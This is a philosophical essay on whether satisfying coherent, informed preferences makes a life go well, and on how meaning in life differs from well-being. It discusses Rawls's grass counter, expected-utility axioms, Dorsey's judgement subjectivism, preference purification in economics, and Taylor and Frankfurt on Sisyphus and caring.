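# Whether Coherent Preferences Are Enough for a Good Life, and What Meaning Adds

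## What coherence, well-being and meaning in life are

Philosophers who study well-being ask what makes a life good for the person who lives it. One influential answer is that a person's life goes well when she gets what she prefers, at least if her preferences fit together and rest on correct information. Critics reply that someone could meet this standard and still lead a meaningless life. The dispute also matters to AI alignment, the project of making AI systems reliably act in accordance with human values. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the dominant practice in alignment treats preferences as an adequate representation of those values.

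The usual test case is a man who counts grass. The political philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, asks the reader to imagine someone whose only pleasure is counting the blades in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent, and he supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls first looks for some hidden explanation, such as an aversion to other people that the counting helps him avoid. But if it is the man's nature to enjoy this and nothing else, and nobody can feasibly change him, Rawls accepts that a life planned around counting is good for him. (Philosophers still disagree about whether to accept this verdict or to reject the theory that leads to it.)

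Rawls reaches this conclusion because he defines a person's good by the plan of life they would choose after careful deliberation with full information, whatever the plan contains. He still expects most people to choose richer lives because, other things equal, people enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more as the activity grows more complex. Someone who can play both chess and checkers, for example, will generally prefer chess. Rawls calls this psychological generalisation the Aristotelian Principle. The grass counter is an exception to it, and Rawls uses him to show that the definition of a person's good would still apply to such a man. On this account, friendship and knowledge have a place in most good lives because of what human beings happen to be like.

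### Coherent preferences

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Rawls assumes that a person who deliberates well can compare any two plans of life, and that these comparisons form a consistent order. Decision theory, which studies the reasoning behind choices, gives the idea of a consistent order an exact form and extends it to choices that involve risk. The standard version comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. They consider preferences over lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities, and they lay down four axioms. In words, and following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the axioms are these:

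- Completeness: given any two options, the person either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then she ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as having B for certain.
- Independence: if she ranks B at least as high as A, she also ranks a given chance of B at least as high as the same chance of A, when both gambles yield the same thing otherwise.

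Each axiom has critics, and there is a separate dispute about whether rationality requires complete preferences. Some people reject continuity because they say they would not accept any risk of death, however small, for ten dollars. But they would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

Independence is harder to defend in a case that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. Suppose someone draws one of 100 tickets. In the first version, you choose between $2,400 whichever ticket comes up and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain $2,400. In the second version, you choose between a gamble that pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and one that pays $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest, and many of the same people choose the $2,500 gamble. Independence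 rules out this pair of choices because the versions differ only in 66 tickets, which pay $2,400 under both options in the first version and nothing under both in the second. Many sensible people are therefore incoherent in the strict sense, and they are not obviously making a mistake.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a way of assigning a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

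EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Nothing in the theorem requires her to do this sum, or to want utility. The numbers summarise her ranking.

Rawls gives no figures for the grass counter, but suppose that an afternoon counting grass has a utility of 1 for him, taking a walk 0.3 and seeing a friend 0. He can choose between a sure walk and a gamble with a 30% chance of counting and a 70% chance of seeing the friend. The gamble's expected utility is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, the same as the walk's, so he is indifferent. He would take the gamble if the chance of counting were 40%, and the walk if it were 20%.

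In practice, an observer works in the other direction, setting counting at 1 and the friend at 0, then adjusting the chance of counting in a gamble between the two until the man is indifferent between the gamble and the walk. That chance is the walk's utility, and Continuity guarantees that it exists. By Independence, the observer can then replace the walk, wherever it is a prize, with the gamble that the man finds equally good. If the walk's utility is 0.3, for example, a coin toss between the walk and the friend amounts to a 15% chance of counting, so he would give it up for a 20% chance. Every lottery over the three outcomes reduces to some chance of counting, and he prefers the lottery that gives him the greatest chance. The general proof works the same way.

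The zero point is arbitrary, so a utility of 0 does not mean that he finds friends worthless. Multiply all three utilities by 10 and add 20, and they become 30, 23 and 20. The gamble is then worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 20 = 23, still the same as the walk. Only the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful. On either scale, the gap between the walk and counting is seven-thirds the size of the gap between the friend and the walk. For the same reason, the figures do not show how well off he is compared with anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that two people can share every preference even if one person's options range from a living hell to a dream come true and the other's from bad to quite bad.

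Suppose a woman has circular preferences. She prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream, and she would pay at least a cent to trade up. She starts with ice cream and pays a cent to exchange it for cake, a cent to exchange the cake for pie, and a cent to exchange the pie for ice cream. She ends up with ice cream again but is three cents poorer, and a trader could repeat the cycle. Decision theorists call this a money pump and use it to defend Transitivity. The argument assumes that she makes each trade without looking ahead. Even granting that, it shows only that she must change at least one of her preferences, because she endorsed every step and dislikes the result. It does not show which one she should change.

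No trader can exploit the grass counter like this. His ranking has no circle in it, and it still wouldn't if he valued seeing a friend at 1 and counting grass at 0. Both rankings satisfy the axioms, which restrict how a person's preferences fit together but not what the preferences are for. Decision theorists accept this openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their subject as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give this limitation as one reason why expected utility theory cannot by itself determine which preferences an AI system ought to respect.

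The woman with the circular preferences might object that, to her, ice cream chosen over pie is a different outcome from ice cream turned down for cake. If she may distinguish outcomes that finely, her preferences are not circular, and almost any behaviour will count as coherent. To prevent this, some decision theorists restrict which differences between outcomes a person may reasonably care about. This is a slight restriction on the content of preferences. It would stop her from treating the two servings of ice cream as different goods, but it would give no reason to think less of counting grass.

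### Having coherent preferences and satisfying them

People can easily move from the claim that a person's preferences are coherent to the claim that her life goes well without noticing that this involves three different claims.

Coherent preferences are not enough for a good life, because a person can have them and see every one frustrated. If the grass counter were locked in a cell with no view of a lawn, he would never count another blade, yet his ranking would be as orderly as before, with the same utilities of 1, 0.3 and 0.

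Another claim is that satisfying one's preferences is enough. A preference is satisfied when the world is as the person prefers it to be, whether or not she feels satisfied. If a novelist wants people to read her books after her death, and they do, her preference is satisfied, although she will never know it. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, explain why the theory is usually stated in terms of preferences rather than desires. If we only counted satisfied desires, a person would be equally well off whether she got the bicycle she mildly wanted or the job she badly wanted, since each satisfies one desire. Her preference for the job over the bicycle captures the difference.

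In its simplest form, this theory holds that one situation is better for a person than another just when she actually prefers it, all things considered. Greaves and Lederman list three standard objections. First, some preferences, such as those behind a gift to charity, do not seem to concern the person's own well-being. Second, preferences may run in a circle, as when someone prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream. It is highly plausible that what is better for her cannot run in a circle like this. She also cannot satisfy all these preferences, because whichever dessert she has, she would rather have another. Third, some preferences rest on mistakes. Ahmed wants to catch a seven o'clock train and wrongly believes that he must leave home at six, so he prefers leaving at six to leaving at half past. It does not follow that leaving at six is better for him.

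These objections lead to the remaining claim, that satisfying coherent and informed preferences is enough. It replaces a person's actual preferences with the ones she would have if she were rational and knew the relevant facts, which philosophers call idealisation, and it counts only preferences about her own life. Information can matter in deeper ways than it does for Ahmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He is offered the chance to become a cook or a gardener outside the monastery, but he stays because he has no idea what either life would be like. He gets what he prefers, but his life might well have gone better outside.

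Greaves and Lederman insist that the word "rational" must not bring in prior judgements about which lives are better, such as the judgement that a life spent counting blades of grass is objectively worthless. Calling the grass counter irrational on that ground would avoid the awkward conclusion that he may be living well, but it would rely on some other account of what is good for people. So anyone who relies on coherent and informed preferences alone has to allow that he may be living well, provided he knows what else he could do and still wants to count. The open question is whether satisfied preferences are enough for a good life, either as they stand or once the person has made them coherent and informed.

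### Well-being and the experience machine

Well-being is what is good in itself for the person whose life it is. It is only one kind of value. A painting by Vermeer may be beautiful, which is also a kind of value, but the beauty is not good for the painting. A donation to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive it, but it may not be good for the donor. Well-being also differs from happiness in the everyday sense of feeling contented, although some theories hold that well-being consists largely in happiness.

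Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonism holds that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theories, which include preference-satisfaction theories, hold that it consists in getting what one wants. Objective list theories hold that certain things, perhaps knowledge, friendship or accomplishment, are good for a person, but not because she enjoys or wants them. Theories from different families can agree about a case but explain it differently. A hedonist and a desire theorist may both approve of the grass counter's afternoon, the hedonist because the counter enjoys it and the desire theorist because the counter wanted it. An objective list theorist will also consider whether the afternoon contained other goods, such as knowledge or friendship.

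Hedonism and desire theories differ on how well life goes for a person who has all the right feelings but little of what she wants. Nozick (1974) describes such a case in *The Experience Machine*. Neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You choose the experiences in advance, but once inside you do not know that you are there. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life, and he expects most readers to refuse. He offers three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in the tank is not brave, kind or witty. Finally, they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

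If the grass counter were put in the machine and enjoyed counting lawns that do not exist as much as real ones, a hedonist would have no ground for saying that he had lost anything. A desire theorist would, because the counter wanted to count grass and there is no grass. This is why the machine has drawn many philosophers from hedonism towards desire theories. In 1989, however, Nozick denied that the machine is defective simply because it fails to give people what they desire. He argued that connection to reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters. On a desire theory, someone who cares only about how his experiences feel gives up nothing by plugging in, but on Nozick's view he does.

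Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure from reading, games and friendship when they believe these things matter for their own sake. Hedonism itself would then predict the reluctance to plug in, so the reluctance is weak evidence against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being holds that philosophers have tended to dismiss hedonism too quickly because of this one case. That criticism seems fair, since the machine clearly shows where hedonism and desire theories disagree but gives less clear evidence of which is right.

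### Meaning in life

Meaning in life is the significance or worth of an individual life. "The meaning of life" often refers instead to the purpose of humanity or the point of the universe, but most analytic philosophers now working on the subject ask about individual lives. The two questions may be connected. Some religious thinkers hold that no life has any meaning unless God has given it a purpose. This is a theory of what gives a life meaning, so someone who rejects it can still use the word in the same sense and think that a doctor or a composer leads a meaningful life in a universe without a purpose.

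The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007) reports substantial agreement that meaning is good for its own sake and comes in degrees, so one life, or one period of a life, can have more of it than another. It also reports fairly wide agreement that meaning differs from happiness. Life in the experience machine could be very happy, but few people would give it as an example of a meaningful life. Meaning also differs from moral goodness, since making a scientific discovery or becoming an excellent dancer can add meaning to a life without making anyone morally better. These distinctions concern what the words mean, so cruelty or misery could still turn out to destroy meaning, but a philosopher who thinks so has to argue for it.

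Well-being and meaning also seem to be distinct, although some philosophers hold that meaning is just an objective kind of well-being. The admiration that Van Gogh's paintings won after he died may have made his life more meaningful, but it is hard to see how it could have made him better off. In the popular picture of Mother Teresa, she gave up much of her own well-being for other people, and this sacrifice made her life more meaningful.

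Philosophers agree much less about what meaning is. The usual examples of what gives a life meaning are love and moral commitment, discovery and wisdom, and creative work, which roughly match the traditional headings of the good, the true and the beautiful. The usual example of a meaningless life is that of Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill for ever. Some philosophers look for a single property that the meaningful examples share, such as making a contribution or going beyond one's own limits. Others think the concept is a cluster of overlapping ideas, such as deserving admiration, having a noteworthy effect and forming a compelling story. A few add that meaning can be negative, so that gratuitous destruction subtracts from whatever meaning a life already had. All of these views are compatible with thinking that a person whose life has little meaning matters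 morally as much as anyone else.

Like Sisyphus, the grass counter has a repetitive task, but he wants to do it, which Sisyphus does not. Someone could therefore agree with Rawls that counting is good for the man, because it is what he most wants with full knowledge of the alternatives, and still think his life has very little meaning.

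## The view that satisfying coherent preferences is enough

Rawls can accept that counting grass is good for the grass counter because, on his account, the man's considered preferences determine what is good for him. This makes Rawls a subjectivist about well-being. Subjectivists hold that a thing is good for a person because she has the right sort of desire for it (Sobel 2009, *Subjectivism and Idealization*). This goes further than saying that people tend to want what is good for them, which an objectivist could also accept.

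### The case for subjectivism

Peter Railton argued in 1986 that whatever is good in itself for a person must connect with something she would find compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. He wrote that denying this would mean accepting "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers now call this requirement the alienation constraint. A man might have friends and a great deal of knowledge but care about neither, and he might not care about them however well he understood them. An objective list theory that counts friendship and knowledge as goods implies that both are good for him anyway. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, treats this as a leading difficulty for such theories.

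The constraint supports only part of subjectivism. It implies that something cannot be good for a person if it leaves her cold, but not that everything she cares about is good for her. Someone could accept the constraint and add that a thing must also be worth caring about to be good for her.

Subjectivists resist this addition by asking where the worth would come from. Raibley considers theorists who say that friendship, knowledge and the rest are excellent in a sense that gives everyone a reason to pursue them, whatever they care about. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called such values "queer" because they would be unlike anything else in the world. A subjectivist has to assume only that people and their attitudes exist, which everyone already believes. This argument will not persuade a reader who accepts objective values on other grounds, but it gives subjectivists a reason to appeal only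 to attitudes.

Subjectivism also seems to respect people's own judgement about their lives. Thoma (2020) credits orthodox welfare economics, which relies on people's preferences, with an anti-paternalist ideal and with humility about what is in other people's interests. But an objectivist can also be humble. Someone who thinks friendship is good for everybody may still doubt that officials know which people should be friends.

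Many subjectivist theories also give people less say over what makes their lives go well than one might expect. Suppose a woman gets most of what she wants but judges that her life as a whole is going badly. If well-being is the sum of her satisfied desires, she may be wrong. Plant (2025) argues in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that individuals decide what makes their lives go well only on theories that base well-being on their satisfaction with life or, equivalently in his view, on their desires about their lives as a whole.

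### Why subjectivists idealise

Few subjectivists think a person's actual desires fully determine what is good for her, because some desires rest on mistakes, as Ahmed's preference for leaving at six does. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Raibley points to urges, such as the urge to knock down icicles, as another problem. On a simple desire theory, giving in to an urge benefits a person as much as achieving something she cares about deeply, if the two desires are equally strong.

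The most influential remedy is to count the preferences a person would have if she were fully informed. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who proposed comparing two things by asking people fully acquainted with both which they prefer. Rawls's definition of a person's good belongs to the same tradition. One difficulty is that tastes change with age for reasons unrelated to information. Raibley points out that a person might prefer one life at 18 and another at 50 or 85, even if she were fully informed each time, and it is unclear which preference should count.

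### Dorsey's judgement subjectivism

The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks subjectivists should look to a person's beliefs about her own good instead of her desires. In *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism*, Kelley (2021) calls this theory judgement subjectivism and sets it out in two steps before arguing against it.

Dorsey starts from the alienation constraint. A recovering addict may badly want a drug without valuing it, and Dorsey thinks that if taking the drug counted as good for her, she would be alienated from her own good. He concludes that a person's good depends on what she values, and that desiring something is not enough to make it good for her.

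Dorsey then has to explain what valuing is. He says that a person values something, in the way that matters for her well-being, when she believes that it is good for her. He regards being a philosopher as part of his own good. He also values the healing of a stranger's broken leg, but not as part of his own good, so it doesn't count toward his well-being. For the same reason, the gift doesn't count toward the well-being of the donor who prefers to give to charity without thinking that it benefits her.

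A person's beliefs about what is good for them can conflict, though. Suppose a woman believes that being a philosopher is good for her, but does not believe that a philosopher's activities are. It is hard to see how she could value being a philosopher without valuing what philosophers do, so she seems both to value being one and not to value it. Dorsey therefore looks to what she would believe if her beliefs were coherent. She would then either believe that the activities are good for her too, or stop believing that being a philosopher is.

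Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, reports that when judgements conflict, Dorsey uses a rule of "minimal mutilation", which eliminates the weaker or more peripheral ones first. If the woman is strongly attached to being a philosopher and has only slight doubts about the daily work, she would presumably lose the doubts. Davies also describes a gourmand who thinks it good for her to eat food from Julia Child's recipes and bad for her to eat French cooking. Since the recipes are French, these judgements conflict, and she must give one up.

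Another woman might believe that being a philosopher is good for her because she expects it to bring fortune and fame. Her beliefs are coherent, but she would drop this one if she knew what the life was like. Dorsey handles this case by requiring full consideration, which means the person must know how a thing is and also consider the other ways it might be. If a woman would value being President of the United States in most circumstances but not if she had children, then what she values is being President while childless.

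The theory is that something is good for a person if and only if she would believe it to be good for her, supposing her beliefs about her own good were coherent and she had fully considered the relevant ways the thing might be.

Dorsey's notion of coherence is weaker than decision theory's. It does not require a complete ranking of lotteries, and a person's judgements can be coherent even if she cannot act on all of them. For example, she may think that each of two cakes would be good for her but have money for only one.

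The coherence requirement still helps avoid a paradox that a theory of desires cannot avoid as easily. Davies recounts a puzzle about a man called Epimenides, who has a desire of strength 5 for an apple, which he does not get, and a desire of strength 10 that his life go badly. If the second desire is satisfied, his life scores 10 − 5 = 5, so it goes well and the desire is not satisfied after all. If the second desire is not satisfied, his life scores −5 − 10 = −15, so it goes badly and the desire is satisfied. Dorsey can avoid the contradiction because nobody can coherently judge that it would be good for her if her life went badly.

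Davies offers a new puzzle that requiring coherence does not solve. Pythagoras gets exactly nine of the things he judges good for him, and he also judges it good for him that fewer than ten of these judgements, including this one, be satisfied. If that last judgement is satisfied, the total is ten, so it is not satisfied. If it is not satisfied, the total is nine, so it is. The judgement is coherent in itself, since it would lead to no paradox if he had got only eight of the other things. A subjectivist could exclude judgements that defeat themselves. Davies wants a reason for the exclusion other than avoiding the paradox, but the problem is narrow and also arises for desire-based theories.

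On Dorsey's theory, the grass counter's afternoons are good for him if he would believe that they are after considering the alternatives. The theory does not also require that grass be worth counting. Sharon Street defends a similar tolerance towards coherent eccentrics. But if the man merely enjoys counting and wants to do it, and would never form the belief that it is good for him, Dorsey's theory implies that it is not good for him.

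### People who believe that nothing is good for them

Kelley bases his objection on this difference between wanting something and believing it good for oneself. Some people are welfare nihilists, who believe that nothing is good or bad for anyone. On one interpretation, the philosopher G. E. Moore was one, and Bart Streumer argues that all normative judgements are false.

Kelley imagines Felicity, a philosophy professor who became a welfare nihilist because of a graduate seminar. She later marries someone kind and is exceptionally happy with them. She and her children love one another, she publishes widely, and she becomes an expert pianist. She dies painlessly at 85 with her family around her.

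Mallory became a welfare nihilist in the same way, but she is a prisoner in a secret government compound, where her captors torture her daily. Her partner has divorced her, her children despise her and her friends have abandoned her. She never sees daylight again and dies at her captors' hands.

Neither woman has incoherent beliefs about her own good, because neither believes that anything is good or bad for her. Kelley stipulates that they would remain nihilists after the fullest consideration. So Dorsey's theory implies that nothing in Felicity's later life was good for her. Dorsey does not discuss what is bad for people, but the natural extension of his theory is that something is bad for someone if she would believe, under the same conditions, that it is bad for her. This extended theory implies that nothing in the compound was bad for Mallory, and that both women's lives after the seminar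 have a value of zero. Yet if Felicity could choose between the two futures, thinking only of her own welfare, she surely should not be indifferent.

A defender might doubt that Felicity is a nihilist, since she marries and practises the piano as if these things were good for her. Kelley replies that Felicity may want pleasure for its own sake and expect to get it from marriage and music. Dorsey cannot easily object, because his own argument began with an addict who wants a drug without believing it is good for her.

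Fuller information might not change Felicity's mind. If it leaves out facts about what is good for her, she may learn everything else and still be a nihilist. If it includes such facts, for example that her marriage is good for her, then the theory is circular, because those facts hold before she forms any belief about what is good for her.

The defender also cannot easily call her irrational. Kelley imagines that she starts with no view about welfare, notices that she does not believe anything is good for her, and then becomes convinced of judgement subjectivism. She infers that nothing is good for her, and a judgement subjectivist has to approve of every step in this reasoning.

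Eden Lin earlier raised a related objection about newborn babies, who can be well or badly off even though they have no beliefs about their own good. Dorsey answers that what connects a creature to its good depends on the kind of creature it is, and changes when a child becomes able to form such beliefs. Even if this answer works for babies, it does not resolve Felicity's case, because she has this ability and used it to conclude that nothing is good for her.

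The philosopher Alan H. Goldman has a more promising reply. He argues that a typical desire includes, among other components, an implicit judgement that its object is good. Felicity may deny in a seminar that her marriage is good for her, but in wanting it as she does, she implicitly judges that it is. When a person's judgements are missing or conflict with the rest of her desires, Goldman looks to her most central rational desires to determine what is good for her.

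Kelley considers a similar view, on which to desire something is for it to seem good to you, and finds it insufficient. A thing can seem good to someone who does not believe it is good, and it can seem good without seeming good *for her*. Goldman's proposal gives the right verdict on both women by making their central desires decisive. This preserves subjectivism but means giving up Dorsey's version of it.

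Kelley notes that hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists can all explain why Felicity's life went well, so his argument does not refute the preference-satisfaction theory. It shows that a person can benefit from things without believing that they benefit her, and I can see no convincing way for Dorsey to accommodate this. The addict remains a problem for anyone who returns to a desire theory. Raibley suggests a middle course, on which valuing something means having a stable attitude towards it, such as love or enjoyment, that one identifies with and that guides one's decisions. Felicity's love for her children would count as valuing, but the addict's craving would not.

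### What justifies idealising

Felicity's case concerns which attitude counts. Another question is why subjectivists should improve on a person's attitudes at all. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch compares improving attitudes to repairing a watch. Repairing a watch makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch, and a better watch will show it more reliably. If the watch's reading *made* it noon, there would be no reason to repair the watch. Enoch thinks subjectivists are in this position, because if a woman's desires make things good for her, there is no independent fact for better desires to reflect more accurately.

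He concludes that subjectivists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to rely on actual desires, but then they get cases like the high school sweetheart wrong. They can avoid this by idealising desires, but apparently only if they treat desires as evidence of a good that exists independently of desire.

Sobel replies with a different comparison, in which someone wants to find out which flavour of ice cream she likes best. She might cleanse her palate before each taste, make sure she is equally hungry every time, and vary the order so that her morning toothpaste does not always spoil the same flavour. These precautions ensure that she is responding to the ice cream itself, and they do not assume that one flavour is best independently of her liking it.

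Sobel argues that informed desires have the same advantage. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, so in a sense her desire is not for the marriage she would actually have. A desire that survives an accurate understanding of its object is more truly a desire for that object. This gives subjectivists a reason to idealise desires without relying on independent values.

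Enoch also argues that idealising undermines the alienation constraint, since what is good for me should suit me as I am, not some better-informed version of me. Sobel answers that visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and it would be odd to refuse on the ground that the desires they would form after hearing the answer are alien to them. This reply is convincing for restaurants but less so for Kelley's example of a man who strongly dislikes Muzak and does not believe it is good for him, though he would want to listen to it if he were fully informed and fully rational. Calling Muzak good for him looks like the sort of alienation Railton wanted to avoid.

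There may also be no such thing as a fully informed version of a person. In earlier work, Sobel himself pointed out that nobody could have an accurate sense of all her possible first kisses, because after several she could no longer experience another as her first. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a rejoinder to Sobel, continues Enoch's side of the argument.

Sobel's answer justifies adding information but does not obviously justify making preferences coherent. The woman with circular preferences over ice cream, pie and cake may already know what each one tastes like. Removing the circle from her ranking would not make her desire for pie more genuinely a desire for pie. The circle is a reason to revise her ranking but, as with the money pump, it is not a reason to give up any particular preference.

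Most subjectivists use idealisation to replace a person's actual values with the ones an improved version of her would have. As Kelley explains, Dorsey thinks that a person's actual values determine her good, and that we can find out what those values are by asking what she would believe under better conditions. The gourmand, for example, either valued some French food all along or never really valued Child's recipes. Dorsey's view answers the worry about alienation more directly than Sobel's does, but it assumes that there was already a fact about which of the two the gourmand valued, and in some cases there may not be one.

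### Purified preferences in economics

Economists have run into the same difficulty with real choices. Welfare economics traditionally measures welfare by how far people satisfy their preferences, which it assumes are stable and unaffected by irrelevant features of the situation. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues that casts doubt on this assumption. The experimenters asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug first and asked whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Both groups were choosing whether to leave with a mug or with money, but the median chooser valued the mug at $3.12 and the median seller at $7.12. People tend to feel losses more than equal gains, which would explain the difference,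 but that does not show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

Many behavioural economists respond by treating inconsistent choices as mistakes. They try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if she had reasoned without error, and measure her welfare by those preferences. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein discuss a cafeteria whose customers tend to choose whatever food is most prominent on the counter. The director has to arrange the food somehow, and Thaler and Sunstein want such arrangements to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They consider a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

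Han Bleichrodt and colleagues propose a detailed method of purification. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about gambles between states of health. The answers violate expected utility theory. The doctor fits a psychological model to them that accounts for the patient's tendencies to distort probabilities and to give extra weight to losses. She then removes both tendencies from the model and chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility.

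Infante and colleagues object that this assumes an inner rational agent with coherent preferences, surrounded by a shell of ordinary human psychology. Psychologists have found no such agent. Some economists appeal to the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, reflective thinking, but there is little reason to expect slow thinking to produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself. Slow thinking evolved later and seems mainly to help when fast thinking runs into difficulty.

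In their thought experiment, a man called Joe takes cake when the cake is at the front of the cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts, together with what he cares about, may not determine which is better for him. If they don't, and he feels drawn to whatever is at the front, he makes no error of reasoning by taking it. He could adopt a fixed preference to be consistent, but he would be inventing it, and there would be no reason to say that Joe had it all along.

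The statistician Leonard Savage had a similar experience with a version of Allais's gambles. His choices violated Independence, which he accepted as a requirement of rationality, so he reconsidered his preferences and reversed one of the choices, feeling that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they doubt that it was the only correct way to remove the inconsistency. A person who reflected in a different order might have reversed the other choice.

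The criticism does not apply to every mistake. Some consumers choose an expensive energy tariff because they cannot work out which of several complicated ones is cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to say these consumers really prefer to pay less, since the energy is identical. They also think methods like the doctor's can be legitimate, provided she treats the result as a simplified model that helps her decide and not as the patient's hidden preferences.

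A defender of purification could also avoid assuming an inner agent by borrowing Dorsey's rule and defining a person's purified preferences as the result of the smallest revision that makes her preferences coherent. But this rule will often fail to give a single answer. If someone values a mug at $3 when choosing and $7 when selling, she could become consistent by settling on either figure or any figure in between, and her existing preferences may not favour any of them.

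The philosopher Daniel Hausman supports purification for a different reason. He thinks preferences are useful evidence of a person's well-being when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted, so it makes sense to remove distortions where possible. But he denies that well-being consists in satisfying preferences, even informed and rational ones. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in their reply to him, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. Hausman can tolerate some gaps and arbitrary choices in purified preferences because he needs these preferences only as a rough guide. But an economist who follows him can no longer claim that satisfying coherent preferences is enough for a good life, and needs another account of the well-being that preferences are evidence of.

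## The view that meaning comes from what a person cares about

The grass counter has coherent preferences, knows the alternatives and gets what he wants, yet many people would still call his life meaningless. Some philosophers agree that coherent preferences are not enough to give a life meaning. They think a person must also care about what she does, which involves more than ranking it above the alternatives, but they deny that it must be objectively worthwhile. This makes them subjectivists about meaning, whatever they think about well-being.

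### Taylor's Sisyphus

The best-known version of this view comes from Richard Taylor's *Good and Evil* (1970). Taylor takes Sisyphus as a picture of a meaningless life and argues that his life is meaningless because nothing ever comes of his work. The difficulty of the work is not the reason, since carrying a pebble up the hill forever would be just as meaningless. A new stone for each climb would not help either if every stone rolled down again. But if the stones stayed at the top and became part of a beautiful and lasting temple, his work would have a point.

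Taylor then imagines that the gods take pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that makes him want to roll stones. As soon as he gets one to the top, he is restless to start again. At first Taylor denies that this makes the life any less meaningless, since the stones still roll back and no temple gets built. He then argues that human life looks much the same from a distance. People work to raise children who will do similar work, and the farmhouse where a family once made plans ends up as a ruin.

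Taylor therefore reconsiders the temple. Suppose Sisyphus hates rolling stones but longs to build a temple, and after ages of work he finishes it. He then has nothing to do for eternity but look at it, which Taylor calls "infinite boredom". The Sisyphus who wants to roll stones never faces this boredom. His existence has a meaning for him, though an irrational one, and Taylor concludes that this is the better kind to have. The family in the farmhouse did not need their work to last, because their interest was in doing it.

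The argument from boredom shows only that a finished achievement is not enough for someone with no further interests. It does not show that interest is enough without achievement, since a Sisyphus who loved designing temples and went on to build another would have both. Taylor later changed his mind. In his 1999 article *The Meaning of Life (III)*, he holds that a drug that made Sisyphus enjoy his task would add no meaning and would merely leave him content with a meaningless existence. On Taylor's later view, Sisyphus would have to design and build something of lasting beauty himself to live meaningfully.

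### Caring and merely preferring

Other subjectivists about meaning have looked for a more convincing attitude than a compulsion implanted by the gods. Harry Frankfurt, one of the most influential, holds that a life is meaningful to the extent that the person cares about or loves something.

A person can prefer something without caring about it. A woman may rank a concert above everything else she could do on Friday evening, yet make other plans without regret if the orchestra cancels. For Frankfurt, caring about something also involves a commitment to the desire for it. If she cared about music, she would want to keep wanting it and would try to revive her interest if it began to fade.

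In *Meaning in Life and Becoming More Fulfilled*, Parmer (2021) describes caring as a set of dispositions. A woman who cares about a friend worries about his troubles, notices when he is uncomfortable, treats his needs as reasons to help and is excited to see him after a long absence. Her caring becomes deeper as these responses grow more intense, and richer as they grow more varied. An observer could not learn any of this just from knowing that she would rather spend Friday with him than alone.

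Arpaly gives a simpler account in *Desire and Meaning in Life*, where to care about something is just to desire it, or its well-being, for its own sake. But she denies that we can tell what people desire just from their choices. A driver who turns left out of habit, on a day when he needs to turn right, does not desire to turn left. A shy teenager may be tongue-tied around the people he most wants to talk to, and so spend his time with people he wants to talk to less.

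On Arpaly's theory, something adds meaning to a person's life if she wants it for its own sake, and sometimes wants it even when it will significantly worsen her balance of pleasure over displeasure. Arpaly excludes desires that humans share with mice, such as the desire for air. One of her examples is a Boston Red Sox fan who endures decades of heartbreak and thinks that one World Series victory made it all worthwhile. A preference ranking could show that the fan puts a victory above her own comfort, but not whether she wants the victory for its own sake or for something else it brings.

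### Reasons to go on living

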